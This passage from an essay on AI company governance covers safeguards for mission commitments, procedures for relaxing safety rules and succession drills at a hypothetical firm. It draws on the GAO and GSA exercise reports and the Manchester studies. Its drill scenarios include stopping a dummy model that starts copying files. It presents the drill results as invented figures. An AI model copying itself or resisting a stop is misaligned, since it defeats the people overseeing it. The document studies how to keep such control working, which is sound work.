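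Several US states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and the two boards went to court. The directors' attempt to stop the sales led Unilever, in 2022, to give the Israeli manufacturer everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. In 2025, Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest at how Unilever had treated the mission.

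Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, which they think was at least partly about safety. They conclude that the directors may have made OpenAI less safe by dismissing him, because he returned and researchers who cared about safety later started competing companies.

The danger is real, but two cases can't show how common it is. Some details are also weaker than they look. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement, but the company also warned of rising costs and made an unpopular bid for a drug company's consumer business in that period. Fried and Reiter count Mira Murati among OpenAI's safety-minded leaders, while Kahn reports that she was involved in refusing computing power to the Superalignment team. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected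 with one of the disputes.

*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, draws the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It blames a structure that left the mission exposed to a parent company with other motives, and argues that the parent should owe the subsidiary trustee-like duties. On this view, the directors failed because they had too little power. Both readings fit the facts, since the directors had enough power to start the fight but not to win it.

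In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, call it "a kind of modest experiment" and explain why they made it possible to change. A large enough majority of shareholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against trustees who act badly. The required majority grows over time because the designers expected to learn from experience and thought that more powerful AI would need firmer commitments. Trustees must consult the company about new appointments. They can request the information they need, but the company can refuse for reasons such as customer confidentiality.

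Fried and Reiter agree that this "kill switch" makes a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely, but they concede that trustees who can be overruled are more likely to do too little. They doubt that shareholders would remove the trustees when humanity was truly in danger, partly because the public and governments would object. That seems optimistic, because people rarely agree beforehand that a danger is real, and shareholders would be judging it with a great deal of money at stake.

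The designers also didn't publish the size of the required majority, so a successor, an employee or a regulator couldn't tell how secure the commitment was. A company that wants credit for a binding commitment should publish the terms on which it can undo it.

### Room to correct mistakes

Even a loyal successor will sometimes need to change a safety rule. The first version of Anthropic's policy required some tests every three months. The company later extended this to six months because the shorter interval had pushed staff to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones. If a founder had made the three-month interval permanent, the company could not have made this correction.

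Fixed numbers go out of date particularly fast. Biden's order and California's law both used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify the most capable models, but engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less computing. California has a state department recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature still has to adopt them, so the correction may be slow.

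Tight rules can also lead people to evade them. If a company can't lawfully change a bad rule, its managers may reinterpret it, as OpenAI could have done with the 20% pledge. Fried says designers should "imagine successors who are not as congenial". That is a reason for caution about both loose and tight rules, since an uncongenial successor might abandon a good rule and an uncongenial guardian might refuse to let anyone fix a bad one.

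The best compromise is to make the procedure for changing a rule much harder to alter than the rule itself. A successor can then correct a mistake, but not secretly, alone or quickly.

### Notice, reasons and consent

A notice period gives opponents of a change time to organise, and its value depends on who is told. Under the charter that Fried and Reiter examined, Anthropic's trust was entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions, which is enough time for a telephone campaign but not for a careful technical review. Public notice reaches many more people but may also reveal a weakness to attackers.

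The drawback of waiting is that a mistaken rule stays in force for longer. Suppose a company's leaders propose ten changes that would relax its rules. Seven would correct mistakes, and three are bad changes that would each last two years before somebody reversed them. A 30-day wait prolongs the seven mistakes by 210 days in total, while the three bad changes would last 2,190 days. If a day under an existing mistake does as much harm as a day under a bad change, the wait is worthwhile as long as it prevents about one bad change in ten. A six-month wait would have to prevent more than half of them.

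Publishing reasons is easier and delays nothing, but it works only if someone can act on them. Anthropic published its 2026 revision, drew plenty of criticism, and did not reverse it. Published reasons still help a successor, who can learn why an old rule existed before removing it.

Requiring a second body's consent is the strongest of these protections because it can stop a change, but it is also the easiest to weaken by replacing people. If the chief executive chooses the second body's members, consent will soon become a formality. If the members choose their own successors, they may become the unaccountable guardians that Fried and Reiter fear. Allowing a larger majority to override the second body after a longer wait reduces both problems. The company can also have one body choose the members and another confirm them.

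These protections should apply mainly to relaxing a rule. A company that discovers a new danger needs to tighten its rules the same day.

### Wexcombe's commitments

Wexcombe starts by rewriting its promises so that a stranger could check them. It had announced "major investment" in safety research. The new promise commits 15% of its computing hours each quarter to work that the head of safety approves. The head of computing measures the total, and the committee chair receives the figures. If the share falls short, Wexcombe makes up the difference in the next quarter before starting any new training run.

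The company assigns each commitment to a responsible post and an alternate, and records both in the same list as the order of succession. When someone leaves either post, they write a short handover note that covers current risks, unfinished tests and any promise the company is close to breaking. If they die or leave suddenly, the alternate writes it from the records.

| Change | Who must agree | Wait | What Wexcombe publishes |
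|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten a rule | The chief executive | None | The new text, within seven days |
| Relax a rule | The chief executive and the board's safety committee, after a written opinion from the head of safety | 30 days | The proposal and the reasons, at the start of the wait |
| Relax a rule after the committee refuses | Two-thirds of the whole board | 90 days | Both sides' reasons |
| Suspend a rule that is itself causing harm | The head of safety and the committee chair together | None; the rule returns after 14 days | The reasons, within seven days |

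At Wexcombe, an acting chief executive can tighten rules but not relax them. Some reorganisations also count as relaxing a rule, because a new leader could otherwise leave the written commitments unchanged and remove the people who carry them out. These reorganisations include abolishing the post of head of safety, leaving it empty for more than 60 days, and making its holder report to whoever approves releases.

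The committee can propose its own new members, but the full board has to confirm them, and the chief executive has no vote. If the head of safety is gone, the senior tester the board approved in advance writes the opinion.

An ordinary board vote could repeal all of this, so Wexcombe puts the procedure in its charter, which the board can't change without the shareholders' agreement. The rules themselves stay in a published policy. The company also includes the 30-day wait in the framework it files under California's law, so the attorney general has a reason to act if a later chief executive ignores the wait.

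Suppose a rival overtakes Wexcombe, and then a new chief executive arrives who wants to cut the safety share of computing power from 15% to 5%. The company publishes the proposal and the reasons for it. The head of safety replies that more efficient testing methods have freed some of the computing power, but that 5% would end the work on detecting hidden goals. After 30 days, the committee refuses 5% and agrees to 11%. The chief executive can take the original proposal to the full board, but would need the support of two-thirds of the directors and another 90 days.

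## Rehearsing the handover and judging whether it would work

Wexcombe now has an order of succession, divided keys, a rule for disputes and a procedure for changing its promises, but nobody has tried any of them. The head of safety's stop login may have expired months ago, and half the night engineers may think the president takes over everything. A company can find such faults with little effort by rehearsing, as long as it records and fixes them.

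### Kinds of exercise

The simplest exercise is a call-out test. Somebody contacts everyone on a list, preferably at an awkward hour, and records who answers and how quickly. The test takes minutes, but it doesn't show whether the people who answer know what to do.

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an emergency sit together and describe what they would do as a facilitator introduces new problems. They can work through several days of events in one afternoon, and may notice that two departments each expect the other to act. But nobody logs in to the real systems, so the exercise doesn't reveal problems such as an expired password.

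In a drill, people carry out one task for real, such as stopping a test system. A command post exercise tests how leaders coordinate in real time while other staff simulate events outside the room. A full relocation is the most demanding because staff have to move to the alternate site and do their essential work there. Any of these can be unannounced, which tests readiness better because people can't prepare, for example by checking their logins the evening before.

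GAO's *Continuity Of Operations* (2007) reports that FEMA then expected federal agencies to test notification and communications every quarter and access to vital records twice a year. FEMA also expected them to test backup power and move staff to the alternate site once a year.

### What auditors found

In June 2006, FEMA ran a government-wide exercise about a threatened attack with weapons of mass destruction. GAO examined the records of eight agencies with important duties in a disaster.

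| What the agency was testing | Tested, with records | Said it tested, no records | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications equipment | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Access to vital records | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Essential functions | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Notifying continuity staff | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Notifying the alternate site | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Backup power | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The only recorded test of backup power happened by accident, when one agency's main power failed and it ran on the backup for several hours. Participation ranged from 13% of continuity staff at one agency to 89% at another. Agencies may have tested the missing items at other times that year, but an earlier GAO review of six agencies found that none had carried out all the tests and exercises that applied to it.

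A more worrying case concerns the General Services Administration (GSA), which would have to find new premises for the president's office and federal departments after a catastrophe. In May 2018 it took part in an exercise about a hurricane hitting Washington. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Office of Mission Assurance 2018 Eagle Horizon Exercise Results* (2020) describes the investigation prompted by an anonymous complaint.

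The agency used a continuity plan from 2012. Its Washington region had no alternate site because the old one had closed the year before. Three of the eight evaluators also had to drive vans, and a fourth had to help run the exercise. During the exercise, one member of the emergency team asked what "reconstitution" meant, although the team was there to practise it. Four managers later couldn't name the person responsible for reconstitution.

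The trained evaluators reported most of these problems, but managers then rewrote their report. The managers raised the ratings on 33 of 56 measures and reduced the number marked "unable to perform" from 23 to 3. They kept the evaluators' original signature page, which made it look as though the evaluators agreed with the changes. The head of the office denied directing anyone to change the report. A draft plan for fixing the problems left out the serious ones but included minor requests for shirts in a mix of sizes and for someone to keep the kitchen tidy.

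We can't tell from one agency how common this is, but it's a good reason to ask who writes the final score. Even honest findings may not get problems fixed. GAO reported that FEMA had completed reviews of only 29% of the disasters from 2017 to 2019 and had no formal way to track whether anyone fixed the problems. The Department of Homeland Security has since set up a tracking system, according to Legis1.

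### Whether exercises improve a real response

Researchers can rarely test whether exercises prepare people for a real emergency, because major emergencies are rare and unpredictable. An exception came in May 2017, when a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, two months after local health services had held two mass-casualty exercises. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester.

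The 36 who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the others did. But they didn't rate their own performance significantly higher, and they were about as likely to say that their role had been clear (92% against 90%). One possible reason is that staff who had practised helped colleagues who hadn't.

The type of exercise seemed to matter. Of those who had joined the real-time exercise, 86% said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38% for the tabletop exercise. Examples from the interviews included a hospital that had fixed simple problems with its blood supply after the exercise. One responder panicked for a couple of minutes, found a card listing the steps for the role, and then "worked like clockwork", but couldn't say whether the same would have happened six months after the training.

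Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence", which is too strong a claim for a small survey in which volunteers judged themselves. Better evidence is scarce. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies of such exercises. Ten measured what participants thought of the exercises and ten measured what they learned, but only two measured whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. One of those two examined the Manchester exercises.

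The strongest reason to rehearse is therefore to find faults. Practice plausibly also makes people faster and calmer, but researchers haven't measured this well.

### What AI companies have rehearsed

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what might follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told her they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

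OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, which it said it doesn't regard as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The planning is mainly about politics, especially how to educate members of Congress before they write new laws. Curi mentions no scenario in which a leader is lost and no drill in which staff practise stopping a model, though the companies may have rehearsed both privately.

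OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of its safety framework, put the Preparedness team in charge of "safety drills". It isn't clear who would run them after the team's disputed reorganisation in 2026.

Companies that use AI seem no better prepared. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals in 2026, and 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, according to BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags*. They could get a first estimate by timing a single drill.

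### Four drills for an AI company

Wexcombe begins with a tabletop exercise, which reveals a gap in its rules. If the chief executive and all three successors fail to answer, nobody is allowed to stop the model for customers. Gruetzemacher raises a similar problem in national emergencies, when responders may need a default procedure if they can't reach the people who control essential infrastructure. Wexcombe decides that if nobody on the list answers within 30 minutes, the duty managers at the two sites can stop the model by acting together.

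It then prepares four drills. All of them use a dummy model on isolated computers, with invented customers and test keys.

| Drill | How to stage it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive unreachable during an incident | An observer takes the chief executive's phones, and the dummy model starts copying files | Minutes until everyone names the same acting holder; minutes until the model stops |
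| Two keyholders lost together | The heads of security and computing stay silent, and the ordinary administrator logins fail | Share of the other keyholders reached within an hour; hours until they rebuild a test key; credentials found expired |
| Removed leader who still has access | A tester gets a copy of the head of security's permissions and an open session, and keeps trying to use them after the "dismissal" | Minutes until the last session ends; credentials that still work after an hour; monitoring jobs that stop by mistake |
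| Two people each claiming to be in charge | One claimant orders a stop and the other orders a release | Minutes until the model stops; forbidden actions that succeed; share of staff who know that neither claimant alone can approve a release |

The second drill is harder than it looks because Wexcombe's recovery key needs three of its five holders, so after losing two, it needs all three of the others. If each holder has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, the chance of reaching three falls from about 99% with all five available to 73%. A sixth holder would raise the 73% to 95% but slightly increase the risk of theft. Wexcombe could also accept a wait of several hours, because the sealed stop credentials don't depend on this key.

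Staff can fail the fourth drill even if they all name the same person. For example, they fail if they all agree that the president is now in charge and release the model on the president's word, because they have agreed on the wrong rule.

### Wexcombe's score

Wexcombe runs the first drill without warning at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, headquarters time. Every five minutes, observers ask each of twelve people separately who holds stop authority. All the figures below are invented.

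| Measure | Target | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes until the model stopped | 20 | 31 | The head of safety's stop login had expired |
| Minutes until all twelve named the same acting holder | 15 | 45 | Four engineers thought the president had taken over |
| People with key access reached within an hour | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | The list had an old number for the operations manager |
| Credentials found expired | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 | The rule that makes passwords expire also applied to emergency logins |

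The observers' notes account for the 31 minutes. The duty engineer took six minutes to start calling the chief executive, waited the required ten and needed three more to reach the head of safety. The other twelve were spent opening the safe at the second site and using the sealed credential, because the login had expired. With a working login, Wexcombe would have finished in 19 minutes. It could save three more by calling the head of safety during the ten-minute wait.

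The other expired credential was the sealed one at headquarters. It made no difference that morning, but it would have if the second site had been out of action.

The confusion about the president is more serious than the slow stop. The model was off after 31 minutes, but for another quarter of an hour some engineers might have restarted it if the president had told them to. Wexcombe puts the current order of succession on the screen engineers use to stop and restart models, and repeats the failed parts of the drill within 30 days.

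A pass would have been weaker evidence than a failure. If the true chance of failure is *f*, the chance of passing *n* independent drills in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. After four straight passes, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is still 53%. After twelve it is 22%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 passes. No company will hold 59 full relocations, but a company can run a call-out test every week and reach 59 in just over a year.

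### Signs visible from outside

Outsiders can't see an expired login, but they can look for signs that a company hasn't settled who takes over.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An oversight post stays empty for months | A trust-elected seat on Anthropic's board, vacant from May 2026 into the autumn | The company is choosing carefully |
| The rules mention an alternate but don't name one | OpenAI's "designated alternative" for approving releases | Secrecy protects the alternate from pressure |
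| An agreement that decides who has power is unpublished | The agreement behind Anthropic's trust | It contains private or commercial terms |
| The same people hold linked posts | Directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards | Few people are qualified |
| An important leader goes on leave and nobody announces who has their powers | None of the cases above | The company has told its staff but not the public |

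A company's refusal to answer questions is a weaker sign than its lack of a plan that can be tested. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't complete a 2026 safety survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risks, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but they may distrust the institute. Euronews (2025) reported that analysts who studied the institute's December 2025 review of eight companies found that none had produced a testable plan for keeping AI under human control.

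Anthropic and OpenAI appear often in the table partly because they disclose more than their competitors. A company that publishes nothing about its governance would show fewer of these signs, so counting the signs is a poor way to rank companies. Dated drill results from an independent checker would be much better evidence.

### Who should check

Internal auditors know the systems and can watch a drill every month, but their careers usually depend on the managers they are judging. Evaluators at the GSA had this problem, and some felt bullied into changing their ratings. Evaluators for the Washington region kept theirs and sent their report straight to the regional administrator, who signed it with the ratings unchanged.

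A board committee is more independent but may not notice a technical failure. At Wexcombe, the committee chair also holds a share of the recovery key and so takes part in some of the drills, which means another director has to judge those.

Outside auditors have the least to lose from a bad score, though the company usually pays them and they depend on it for access. Two days before the 2006 exercise, the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that its staff couldn't watch, despite an earlier agreement, and GAO didn't get the records until the following March. A contract or a law should therefore guarantee auditors access, and the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are an obvious opportunity to do this.

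Wexcombe uses all three. Internal auditors run the drills, and evaluators with no other job that day send their scores to the committee and to managers at the same time. Managers can add comments but can't change a rating. Once a year, an outside auditor chooses a drill and a date without telling the company. Each fault has a deadline and a named person responsible for it, and stays on the committee's list until a new test shows that the repair works.

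### Objections to drills

The record of a good drill lists who can stop the model, how to reach them and which credentials failed, all of which would help an attacker. Wexcombe limits the full record to the people who need it for repairs and publishes only the date, the type of drill and whether it met its targets. It also fixes any faults before publishing the result.

An attacker could also pretend that a real attack was a drill, so staff treat every alarm as real unless the observers confirm through a separate channel that it is a drill. Anyone who sees a real problem during an exercise can end it with an agreed phrase.

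Large exercises can disrupt work, so it helps to keep each one narrow. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review of health exercises, also reports a lesson from Ireland that testing too many parts of an emergency plan in one exercise can leave the public health response with too little attention. Wexcombe's first drill occupies a few dozen people for an hour and doesn't interrupt any service that customers use. Some disruption is unavoidable, though, because a company can't know whether its backup works unless it switches to it. In the 2006 exercise, six of the eight agencies didn't test their backups.

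Drills also become routine, as people learn the script and the same capable person solves the problem each time. Skryabina and colleagues found that the Manchester response relied too heavily on experienced staff who had recently attended an exercise. Wexcombe varies the hour and the fault, and sends home whoever performed best in one drill before the next begins. It also repeats each drill at least twice a year, since nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. English hospitals have to hold a major live exercise only once every three years, by which time many of the last one's participants may have left.
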